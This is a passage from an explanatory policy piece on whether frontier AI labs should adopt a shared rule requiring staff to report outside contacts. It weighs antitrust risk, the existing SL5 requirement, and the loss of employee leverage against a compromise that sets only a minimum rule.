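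Labs that agreed on a shared reporting rule could face antitrust problems, because US law restricts agreements between employers that reduce competition for workers. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Apple, Google and four other technology companies of agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. A shared security rule is easier to defend than a no-recruiting agreement, but labs would risk a lawsuit if they privately settled on the same terms to stop employees from leaving for better ones. They would be safer adopting a public standard written by an outside body, or asking Congress or an agency to set one.

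When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it proposed "a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard" for companies that build frontier models. The proposal does not mention contact reporting, though a security standard could include it. The SL5 Standard already requires staff with sensitive access to report contacts, so labs could use that requirement as a starting point.

The main objection to a rule common to all labs is that employees would lose their best defense against a bad rule. A researcher who thinks her lab's questions are unfair can now move to a rival, and the risk of losing her gives the lab a reason to listen. That pressure would mostly disappear if every lab asked the same questions. Labs could keep some of it by agreeing only on a minimum, such as a duty to report offers of money for secrets and threats against relatives. Any lab that also wanted to ask about partners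 and friends would have to justify those questions to applicants who could work elsewhere.
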